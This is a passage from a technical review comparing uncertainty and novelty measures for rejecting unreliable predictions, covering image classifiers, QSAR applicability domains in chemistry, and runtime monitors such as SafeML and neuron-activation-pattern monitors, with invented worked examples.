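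Guérin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different tests. Besides simulating a perfect novelty detector, they compared six real monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar or altered images. The monitors ranked differently at detecting novelty than at detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not of novel images. For monitors that needed a threshold, they chose the best threshold for each test, so the results are better than an engineer should expect in use.

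They also tried drawing the boxes without the few training images that the classifier gets wrong, which tend to have unusual features that stretch the boxes. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of rejections that were justified. The change would make no sense for a detector meant only to flag unfamiliar images, since a misclassified training image is still familiar.

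### Newer tests

Results from 2026 support the distinction between the two tasks, but they also suggest that the scores work better together. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give a system one score for novelty and one for error, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both thresholds.

A comparison of two networks trained on CIFAR-100 shows why a joint test is needed. One was trained normally and the other with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but the ordinary network was better at separating its own mistakes from its correct answers, so neither result alone would settle which network to use. The ordinary network did better on the joint test.

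One of their joint metrics, DS-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right and come from familiar images. Recall is the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The metric is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

at the best pair of thresholds. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 inputs, the perfect novelty detector would score 0.950, the perfect error detector 0.942, and the two together 0.974. The error detector comes last because the metric counts every accepted novel input as a failure, including the 60 that the model got right. That is reasonable for unknown classes, where the model can't be right, but it would be the wrong metric for a camera in fog.

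Using two scores can't do worse than using one on this metric, because setting one threshold low enough disables that score, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Li, Sha and colleagues report clear gains from the second score when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones, but only marginal gains when they are similar. We would expect this pattern from feature collapse, although their test does not isolate it as the cause.

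Shin and Kim report that feature distances designed to detect unfamiliar images are consistently worse at predicting errors than the maximum softmax probability. Their explanation is that much of a feature distance reflects how well an image fits one class rather than another, information the classifier's last layer has already used. In their tests with ViT-B/16, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the softmax.

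Their own method, CANARY, tries to keep only what the softmax misses. It removes the 512 strongest directions of variation from the features. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image that the network correctly assigned to the same class. It then converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles among correctly classified images, much like conformal p-values, and combines them:

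w ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) ln(distance percentile)

If w is 0.8, an image with percentiles of 0.50 for softmax and 0.01 for distance scores −1.48, while one with percentiles of 0.30 and 0.60 scores −1.07. The first image has the higher softmax confidence but the lower combined confidence because it is so unusual for its predicted class.

CANARY matched or improved on the softmax in 382 of 385 tests, each pairing one of five networks with a set of altered or unusual images, as measured by AURC minus its best possible value. Shin and Kim tuned it using only ordinary, familiar images, which is a point in its favour. But the gains can be small. For two versions of ViT-B/16, they were 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC. Most of the tests may also be closely related, since there were 77 per network and a standard set of artificial corruptions alone has 75 variations, so the count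 of 382 may make the evidence seem broader than it is.

The largest gains came on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and drawings of known objects. These tests measure error detection within known classes, so they don't show whether CANARY would detect an unknown class.

The older finding has partly held up. The maximum softmax probability is still hard for any single score to beat at detecting errors, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still treats it and closely related scores as the baselines a new score must outperform. The newer work shows that a carefully chosen distance can add information to the maximum softmax probability.

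### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, propose two numbers that describe a system at the threshold it will use:

- The remaining error rate is the number of wrong predictions accepted, divided by the number of all inputs.
- The remaining accuracy rate is the number of right predictions accepted, divided by the number of all inputs.

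The remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate add up to the share of inputs that the system accepts. On CIFAR-10, Henne and colleagues could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% if they tolerated a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. At that point the system accepts 77% of images, and about 2.6% of the accepted predictions are wrong. It rejects the other 23%, more than half of which it would have classified correctly.

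Neither rate is much use alone. Rejecting half of all images at random would cut the remaining error rate on CIFAR-10 to about 6%, but the remaining accuracy rate would fall to about 44%. Rejecting every image would reduce both rates to zero.

Henne and colleagues compared the softmax, dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential learning, which trains a network to output a measure of the evidence for each class. They tested these methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off overall, and learned confidence was a strong second on CIFAR-10. They left out the traffic-sign result for evidential learning because it did too poorly.

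In the comparison by Bloomfield and colleagues, ensembles with a threshold of 0.9 performed similarly to learned confidence with a threshold of 0.7. The ensembles almost never gave a confidence below 0.2, while learned confidence was often low even for correct predictions.

An invented example with six images shows how this can happen.

| Prediction | Ensemble | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
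| Right | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With thresholds of 0.9 for the ensemble and 0.7 for learned confidence, both measures accept the four correct predictions and reject the two wrong ones. If an engineer replaced the ensemble with learned confidence and left the threshold at 0.9, the system would also reject two correct predictions. Replacing learned confidence with the ensemble and leaving the threshold at 0.7 would be more dangerous, because the system would accept a wrong prediction.

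Henne and colleagues tested learned confidence on VGG16, a fairly large network, because it worked better there, but they mostly discuss the other methods on a small six-layer network. This weakens the comparison, especially for learned confidence, because the results reflect the choice of network as well as the method. The softmax did much worse on VGG16 than on the small network, so its good results on traffic signs may not carry over to larger networks.

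Bloomfield and colleagues note that, on traffic signs, some methods kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80% with a remaining error rate below 0.1%. They take this to suggest that requirements in this form might be feasible, but say that performance would need to improve significantly. All the test images were of familiar kinds, so neither rate includes errors on unknown signs. The definitions would allow such errors to be counted, but someone would have to add unknown signs to the test set and decide how common to make them.

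### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can correct a score's scale. Platt scaling, for example, turns a score s into a probability with the formula

1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

and uses predictions with known outcomes to choose a and b. It can turn an unlimited score, such as a Mahalanobis distance with its sign reversed, into a number between 0 and 1 that roughly matches how often the classifier is right. It could also bring the ensemble and learned confidence onto a common scale, so that the same threshold would mean about the same thing for both.

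Platt scaling leaves predictions in the same order as long as a is positive, so a wrong prediction that ranked above a right one still does. Jaeger and colleagues found that, after Platt scaling, the Mahalanobis distance gave competitive calibration when used with the vision transformer, although it was among the worst scores for ranking errors below correct predictions on familiar images. A user could get well-calibrated probabilities from it that were of little help in choosing which predictions to reject.

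Temperature scaling can change the order of real images, as it did for the two inputs in the earlier example. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-1K, it raised the AUROC for detecting far images from 0.852 to 0.876, which would be impossible if the order had stayed the same.

Rounding may account for some of that gain. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which cannot distinguish values extremely close to 1. If the top logit exceeds the only other logit by 20 for one image and by 30 for another, both probabilities round to exactly 1, and the two predictions tie. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding in 82% of cases. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax also reduces the problem. In this case a change of scale does improve the ranking,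 but only by preserving an order already present in the logits.

Recalibration also cannot change what a score responds to. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the familiar images that it labels "cat" with a certain confidence, and recalibration sets that confidence to 0.95. The classifier is then given images of dogs, an unfamiliar class, whose features are identical to those of the cats. If dogs make up 10% of the images with that score, only 85.5% of the "cat" labels are right. Recalibrating on the new mixture could lower the confidence to 0.855, which would be correct on average. But cats and dogs would still get the same value, and it would be wrong again if the proportion of dogs changed.

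Calling a novelty score "confidence" can hide this problem from users. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) converted novelty scores for medical models, including the Mahalanobis distance, into a "confidence score". In its user study, this score helped participants trust only results with high scores when making a medical decision. This helps protect against unsuitable inputs, such as the wrong kind of photograph. But a high confidence score means only that the input resembles the training data, and a model can still misdiagnose a typical photograph of a mole.

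## Molecular property prediction: distance to known compounds against the model's own estimates

Chemists use machine learning to predict from a compound's structure alone whether it will, for example, block a protein or cause mutations. Making and testing compounds is slow and expensive, so the predictions help chemists decide which ones to make. The models, called quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, learn from compounds that laboratories have already tested. Their inputs are descriptors, numbers that summarise a molecule's structure. One common kind is the fingerprint, a string of bits in which a 1 means the molecule contains a certain substructure.

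A QSAR model's applicability domain is the region of chemical space where its predictions are reliable enough to use. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* lists the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's five principles for such models, one of which is a defined domain. Researchers draw the domain's boundary in very different ways. *An Explainable 2D-QSAR Machine Learning Approach for Predicting COX-2 Inhibitory Activity* uses similarity to known compounds. It averages a compound's similarity to its five nearest training compounds, and places the compound outside the domain if that average is below the 5th percentile for the training set. *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* instead uses the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and calls a compound "out-of-domain" if the model gives it a probability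 between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Two compounds, opposite verdicts

Chemists usually compare fingerprints by their Tanimoto similarity. *Machine learning prediction of bile salt export pump inhibition* gives the formula

c / (a + b − c)

where a and b are the numbers of 1s in the two fingerprints and c is the number of positions where both have a 1. The result is 1 for identical fingerprints and 0 for fingerprints with no 1s in common.

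In this invented example, compounds A and B are the training set. The model has learned to associate the first substructure with activity and the second with inactivity, and it ignores the rest. It estimates the probability that a compound is active as 1 / (1 + exp(−3(x₁ − x₂))), where x₁ and x₂ are the bits for those two substructures.

| Compound | Fingerprint | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of being active |
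|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (active) | 1011 1111 0000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| B (inactive) | 0111 1111 0000 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C (new) | 1111 1111 0000 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| D (new) | 1000 0000 1111 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.95 |

Compound C shares seven 1s with each training compound, so its similarity to both is 7 / (8 + 7 − 7) = 0.875, but the model can do no better than chance on it. Compound D has almost nothing in common with the training set, yet the model's prediction for D is confident. A similarity rule would accept C and exclude D, while a rule based on the model's probability would do the reverse.

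The model may be right about D if the first substructure really causes the activity. But D's last four substructures never occurred in training, so the model could not have learned whether one of them blocks the activity.

### Ten datasets and six classifiers

In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) tested which kind of measure reduces errors more. They used ten public datasets of 186 to several thousand compounds and six types of classifier, including random forests, support-vector machines and ensembles of neural networks. Each task had two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic.

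Seven of the measures use only the descriptors. Six of these come from three quantities: the distance to the fifth-nearest training compound, the average distance to the nearest five, and the length of the average vector to those five. (Vectors to neighbours on all sides largely cancel out, so a long average vector suggests that the model is extrapolating.) Klingspohn and colleagues computed each quantity with both Euclidean distance and 1 minus the Tanimoto similarity. The seventh measure uses cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between descriptor vectors.

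The other measures come from the trained classifier. The simplest is its estimated probability for the predicted class. Another is the standard deviation of the predictions in an ensemble. A third combines the two by taking a bell curve with the ensemble's average and standard deviation and measuring the area on the opposite side of 0.5 from the average. If the average is 0.7, this area is 0.02 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.31 for a standard deviation of 0.4.

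Their AUROC measures how well a ranking separates the two classes, not right predictions from wrong ones. Compounds predicted to be active come first, starting with the most reliable predictions, followed by those predicted to be inactive, ending with the most reliable. An accurate classifier therefore scores well even if the measure orders its predictions at random. The expected score for a random order is the average of the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of the two classes that it identifies correctly. The best possible score is

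1 − (1 − sensitivity)(1 − specificity)

These are some of the results for random forests. Ames is a test for mutations in bacteria, hERG is a potassium channel in the heart that drugs should not block, and Liver concerns liver toxicity. The last column gives the number of datasets on which the measure did significantly better than a random order.

| Measure | Ames | hERG | Liver | Better than random |
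|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 10 of 10 |
| Standard deviation of the trees | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 8 of 10 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 5 of 10 |
| Average Euclidean distance | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Average Tanimoto distance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0 of 10 |

On Ames, the random forest has a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770, so ranking its predictions by confidence would score 0.797 if the ranking were random and 0.959 if it were perfect. The class probability closes about 45% of that gap and cosine similarity about 8%. The two average distances do no better than a random ranking.

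For all six classifiers, no input-similarity measure beat any of the classifier's own measures when results were rounded to two decimal places, though some tied. The differences were small on Liver, where the classifiers did little better than guessing and their probabilities were also unreliable.

On Ames, the random forest's error rate stayed below 10% among the 30% of compounds with the highest class probabilities. Rejecting the least certain 20% of predictions would avoid most of the range where the error rate was above 30%. When Klingspohn and colleagues sorted the same predictions by distance or cosine similarity, the error rate hardly changed from one end of the list to the other.

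They attribute this to the position of the boundary between the classes. An isolated compound may be on the wrong side because the classifier had too little data there to place the boundary well, or it may be at the far edge of its own class, a long way from the boundary, where the classifier is usually right. Both compounds can be equally far from the training data, so a measure that ignores the training labels cannot distinguish them. Familiar compounds near the boundary are often harder to classify because the classes overlap there. Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with very different activity, like A and B, an activity cliff.

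Klingspohn and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to reduce the error rate must use the classifier's own estimates, and that distance to known compounds is better suited to detecting when a project has moved into new kinds of chemistry. However, their evidence mostly concerns familiar kinds of compounds. They split nine of the ten datasets at random, which tends to leave close relatives of each test compound in the training set. Even the most "novel" compounds in such a test are unusual members of the same collection as the training compounds.

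### Predicting a number instead of a class

A model that predicts solubility returns a number, so there is no class boundary and no built-in class probability. Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty of such predictions:

- the variance among the predictions of 16 networks, or of 16 versions of one network
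- a variance that the network itself learns to output beside its prediction
- the average distance to the eight nearest training compounds, using either fingerprints or the network's features
- the variance from a second model, such as a random forest, that makes predictions from the network's features

They also tried random forests and another standard method directly on the fingerprints. The five datasets covered solubility, solvation energy, atomisation energy and lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat), which was measured in one dataset and calculated by a formula in another.

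Even "Tanimoto distance" has more than one definition. Hirschfeld and colleagues use −log₂ of the similarity, while Klingspohn and colleagues subtract the similarity from 1. Suppose one compound has similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 to its two nearest neighbours, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting from 1 gives average distances of 0.50 and 0.45, so the first compound looks more novel. Using the logarithm gives 1.00 and 1.24, so the second compound looks more novel.

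No method was best in every test. Hirschfeld and colleagues measured how well each method ranked compounds by the size of the prediction error, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the network that outputs its own variance, the correlation was about 0.65 on calculated lipophilicity and 0.1 on measured lipophilicity. Keeping only the quarter of predictions with the lowest variance cut the typical error by 75% on the calculated values but increased it on the measured ones. Noise may explain part of the difference, since the laboratory measurements can be off by about half a unit on a logarithmic scale and cover a narrow range.

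They suggest a random forest trained on the network's features as a reasonable first choice. But they found no property of a dataset that predicts which methods will fail on it, so choosing a method still takes trial and error.

Distances need rescaling before they can estimate error. Hirschfeld and colleagues fitted a straight line, variance = a × uncertainty + b, for every method. For many methods the best-fitting a was close to zero, which gives every molecule nearly the same variance.

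### New chemical series

Drug projects work through chemical series, families of compounds built around a shared core, or scaffold. A model trained on past series has to make predictions about the next one, and a random split does not test this. When Hirschfeld and colleagues kept compounds with the same scaffold together in the split, the rankings became only slightly weaker in most cases, but calibration worsened more. On calculated lipophilicity, several methods were several times further from the correct error ranges than in any random split.

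In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) instead divided the results of 15 AstraZeneca laboratory tests, or assays, into five periods by date. They trained models on earlier periods and tested them on later ones. Eight assays measured general properties such as solubility, and their compounds changed little over time. The other seven measured activity against one project's target, and their compounds changed much more as chemists moved between chemical series.

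Using an ensemble of 25 networks instead of a single network helped less when compounds were unfamiliar, although in theory it should help most then. On the general assays, the ensemble was among the best-calibrated methods in 13 of 24 tests, and a single network was in 5. On the project assays, where compounds were less familiar, the counts were 13 and 11 out of 21. Recalibration, including Platt scaling, also worked less well the more the test compounds differed from those used to recalibrate.

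Random forests, which Klingspohn and colleagues recommend as a starting point, did poorly on the project assays. On one assay, a forest's probabilities separated active from inactive compounds with an AUROC of 0.437, worse than chance, while a single neural network reached 0.586.

These results weaken the case for relying on the model's own estimates with new series, but they do not show that distance would do better, because Friesacher and colleagues did not test a distance measure. The researchers also suspect that changes in the share of active compounds caused much of the problem, and structural distance does not measure those changes.

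In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the test harder on six tasks by holding out the scaffold groups that were most isolated and had the most unusual physical and chemical properties, which they selected without looking at the labels. One task was to predict whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain. On the held-out groups for that task, one neural network tended to score compounds that do pass below those that don't, so choosing the highest scores would favour the wrong compounds.

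A model's uncertainty can also fail to rise on unfamiliar compounds. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) used the uncertainty from an evidential network to detect new scaffolds. On BACE, a set of compounds tested against an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, the AUROC was 0.445, so the network tended to be less uncertain about new scaffolds than familiar ones. Dropout reached 0.675 on the same data, and the evidential network reached 0.603 on another dataset. The paper's explanation for the BACE result is that potency varied widely within the familiar series. Another possible explanation is that the network had trained on many of the "new" compounds. The training set came from a random split and the new scaffolds from a separate split of the same data, so the two would overlap unless the researchers removed duplicates.

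Two other studies give novelty a larger role than Klingspohn and colleagues do. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* found that networks trained to predict the spread of outcomes ranked errors well on familiar data but did not respond to domain shift. Ensembles detected unfamiliar inputs but ranked errors less precisely. Combining the two gave both advantages but required more computation. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2026) trains one model both to predict activity and to reconstruct the molecule, and uses poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. Across more than 30 datasets, it reports that this "unfamiliarity" reliably predicted how well the classifier performed. This challenges the 2017 result, although predicting performance across groups of molecules is easier than identifying individual errors, and the measure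 depends on a trained network.

### What distance adds

Chemists can compute a distance between fingerprints without a trained model. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) points out that they can do this before training to see where a model is likely to perform poorly, though the paper describes the distance as less useful for assessing the applicability domain than for its other uses.

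A confidence measure that is independent of the model matters most when a program searches for molecules that the classifier scores highly, as *PROFIS*, a tool for designing new compounds, does. Because the search selects for high confidence, every molecule it proposes has a high score, including any that the classifier gets wrong. *PROFIS* therefore defines the applicability domain by similarity to the three nearest training compounds.

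Distance can also reveal errors that the members of an ensemble share. *Structure-Preserving Excess Gibbs Learning for Multicomponent Phase Equilibria*, a study of simulated liquid mixtures, notes that if every member has the same bias, their predictions agree perfectly and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is zero. In the study's pooled results, a simple rule based on distance from the training temperatures tracked errors better than the ensemble did. Pooling also made the ensemble look better than it was within the training range, because its uncertainty and errors were both higher outside that range but only weakly related inside it.

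The distance is not fully independent of the model's own estimates. If the model uses the same fingerprints as the distance, neither can distinguish two molecules with identical fingerprints. *Confidently Uncertain*, which predicts how long chemicals persist in soil, omits a distance measure because the model's calibrated uncertainty already tracked accuracy well and a similarity score would be harder to interpret.

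That argument applies only to compounds similar to those tested, and distance can show which compounds those are. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* tested a model on 209 PFAS, persistent pollutants often called "forever chemicals", holding out whole clusters of related compounds. The AUROC for predicting activity was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759 across the four quarters of compounds, ordered from least to most similar to the training data. Within that range, similarity was almost unrelated to accuracy, much as Klingspohn and colleagues would expect.

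By the same measure, the 20,793 PFAS outside the test were generally less similar to the training compounds. The median test compound had an average similarity of about 0.45 to its five nearest training compounds, but only 46.9% of the untested compounds reached 0.3, and 12.2% reached 0.5. Most were further from the training data than any compound in the test. The model would still return a probability for each of them, but the test provides no evidence of how often those probabilities would be right.

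## Runtime monitors for data drift, unusual activations and hardware faults

The researchers had to make the PFAS comparison only once for the whole collection of compounds. A system in continuous use needs repeated checks, because its inputs can change gradually after testing ends, which engineers call data drift. The hardware that runs the model can also fail. Runtime monitors look for such problems during operation. Some compare recent inputs with the training data, some look for unusual activity among the network's neurons, and some check the network's arithmetic.

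### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data, one feature at a time. They use the empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the data at or below each value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two such functions.

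Suppose five training images have brightness values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and five recent images have 35, 52, 55, 65 and 70.

| Brightness | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images at or below | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent images at or below | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
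| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The KS distance is 0.6, the gap between the two functions at a brightness of 50. SafeML can also use other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the functions. Here that area is 15.4, in units of brightness, so the two distances need different thresholds.

Two samples of five from the same source differ by a KS distance of at least 0.6 about 36% of the time, so SafeML collects a buffer of inputs before comparing them with the training data. With a large training set and n recent inputs, chance produces a KS distance above roughly 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.19 for 50 inputs and 0.02 for 5,000, so with enough data even a harmless difference becomes statistically significant. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, lists significance tests and distance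 measures as separate techniques. A test checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain, and a distance measures how much they differ.

### A window of inputs or a single prediction

SafeML computes one number for a whole window of inputs, unlike most of the measures in the earlier examples, which score each prediction separately. That number provides little information about any single input in the window.

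Replacing one image in a window of 50 can change the KS distance by at most 0.02, however strange the new image is. A shorter window doesn't solve the problem. With a window of one image, the distance from a large training set is at least about 0.5, even if the image's brightness is exactly the training median.

A window can also look unusual when every input in it is familiar. While a car waits at a red light, its camera may record 50 almost identical pictures. Their brightness values are nearly equal, so the KS distance is again at least about 0.5. An engineer could space the samples further apart, but the monitor would then take longer to raise an alarm.

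Even if the monitor uses every picture, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 1.7 seconds to fill a window of 50, and a car at 108 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an online system that detected drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests per second. At that rate, the model could answer about 41,000 requests before the alarm. A window monitor can support a claim that current conditions resemble the training data, but not that the system will reject a particular wrong prediction.

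### How well distances predicted accuracy

Aslansefat and colleagues convert the distances into estimates of a classifier's accuracy. If the estimate is too low, the system hands control to a person or a backup. They first tested this on artificial datasets. In one, called XOR, the class depends on the combination of two features, and neither is informative alone.

A classifier that separates the classes with a straight line can't solve XOR, and in its worst test round it was right 51% of the time. The KS distance gave an accuracy estimate of 77% and another distance gave 99%, both much too high. Four other, more flexible classifiers were right at least 97% of the time in every round, and for them the KS estimate was slightly too low, at about 93%.

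These tests also involved little drift, since the training and test points came from the same dataset. The same is true of a larger test in which classifiers had to recognise attacks in simulated network traffic. Aslansefat and colleagues split each day's traffic at random and repeated the split 100 times. They found a meaningful correlation between distance and accuracy and judged KS the most effective distance overall, but they call the findings preliminary. They also warn that the distance can rise without any loss of accuracy, because some classifiers tolerate a change in the data.

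### Scope compliance

The original method had no rule for choosing the threshold or buffer size. *Keep your Distance* (2022) supplied a procedure for both. Later work connects the distances to scope compliance, which means that a system is operating in the conditions its developers built it for. A detector for German stop signs, for example, is out of scope when the car enters France.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) shows why this matters to a safety argument. Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure within the intended scope, and q the probability of being outside it. Nobody has test results for every condition outside the scope, so the cautious assumption is that the system always fails there. The overall probability of failure is then at most

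p(1 − q) + q

If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the limit is 0.011. Almost all of it comes from q, so improving the model's accuracy within its scope would hardly lower the limit.

In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replace SafeML's yes-or-no threshold with a number from 0 to 1. They build windows of 50 traffic-sign images with accuracies from 0% to 100%, using artificial fog and frost to cause errors. They fit a curve that converts SafeML's distance measure into an expected share of wrong predictions. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% of the predictions in the window are likely to be wrong, but does not show which ones.

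The table gives their results for the KS distance. The monitor should reject a window if more than half of its predictions are wrong.

| Corruption in the test | Windows rejected | Wrongly rejected | Bad windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

False alarms were more common when the corruption differed from the one used in calibration. The published counts are also inconsistent. Every distance measure was tested on the same windows, so the correct rejections and misses should add up to the same number of bad windows for each. For fog and frost, they add up to 12 for KS but to 8 or 9 for the other five measures.

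Farhad and colleagues raised the accuracy limit to 60% and compared their method with the earlier fixed thresholds. For KS, the new method rejected 139 windows, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15. The published threshold rejected 89, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97, while a retuned threshold rejected none. The totals disagree here too, but not by enough to explain the difference. The new method had an advantage, though, because it was calibrated on the same kinds of corruption used in this test.

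Farhad and colleagues' version of SafeML depends partly on the model, although SafeML's supporters describe the method as model-independent. Distances between individual pixels separated the images poorly, so Farhad and colleagues used features from the network's last layer. They argue that the network serves only to extract features, but feature collapse can still make unfamiliar images hard to detect by distance. They also average the distances over all features, so small changes in most features can mask a large change in one.

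Since then, researchers have applied SafeML to robots and to drone inspection of wind turbines. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German standard on machine-learning uncertainty, cites SafeML. But *Q-SafeML* (2025) still calls threshold tuning a challenge. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* concludes that no single drift measure suits every system. It describes a framework called Augur, which introduces controlled drift during development and checks which measures follow the resulting changes in performance, a more direct test than the early SafeML experiments.

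### Recording which neurons are active

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a monitor that assesses each prediction separately. Its four-step procedure uses neurons whose output is either zero or positive, so it can easily record each one as off (0) or on (1).

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
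2. For each class, store the on-off patterns of a layer near the output.
3. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions where two patterns differ.
4. In use, compare each new pattern with the set for the predicted class, and raise a warning if it is not there.

Suppose the stored patterns for "car" are 11010 and 11000, and a picture that the network labels "car" produces 10010. This differs from the first stored pattern in one position and from the second in two. The monitor raises a warning if the tolerance is 0 but not if it is 1.

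The set grows quickly with the tolerance. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern covers 41 patterns at a tolerance of 1 and 821 at a tolerance of 2. The table gives results for a network that misclassifies 1.19% of handwritten digits. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Tolerance | Images with a warning | Share of warnings where the network was wrong | Share of all errors caught |
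|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The monitor becomes more precise as the tolerance rises, but it catches far fewer errors. Cheng and colleagues highlight the result for a tolerance of 2, where the monitor almost never raises a warning and misses 84% of the errors.

They built a second monitor for stop signs, using only the quarter of the layer's neurons that most influence that class. At a tolerance of 0, it raised a warning on 32.92% of images, and 10.13% of those images were misclassified. At a tolerance of 3, it raised a warning on 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. They suggest choosing the tolerance with validation images, but they also report their results on validation images, so results on new data are likely to be somewhat worse.

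Cheng and colleagues argue that certification should be easier because every warning is guaranteed to concern a pattern outside the stored set. The prediction may still be correct, as it was for more than two-thirds of the warnings about digits at a tolerance of 2.

On-off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds, so values of 0.01 and 10 look the same. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) extends the method by using two bits to record which of four intervals a value falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second interval to the third changes two bits, but moving from the first to the third changes only one.

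### Does a new pattern come from the input or the model?

Like other signals from inside a network, a new activation pattern can result from an unfamiliar image or from the network mishandling a familiar one. It can also result from a fault in one of the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Engineers who have an undamaged copy of the network can run the same image through it. If the copy produces a different pattern, that would point to a fault.

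A lasting rise in the number of warnings is easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign that the data have shifted and the network needs an update. Used this way, the activation monitor also assesses a window of inputs. However, a permanent hardware fault could cause the same rise.

The 2026 runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows that such monitors are still far from practical use. It included monitors of image properties and of network values, as well as one that checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range. The last column of this table gives the share of images on which errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

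| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Network values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

All figures are shares of the ordinary test images. Only the network monitor did much better than chance at finding errors. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves too little availability for a safety-critical system.

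In the strongest artificial fog, the image monitor rejected 95% of all images, although the network made errors on only 29.3%. Results with added noise were similar. An environmental guard is meant to reject images in such conditions, but a system that stops whenever there is fog needs a safe way to stop.

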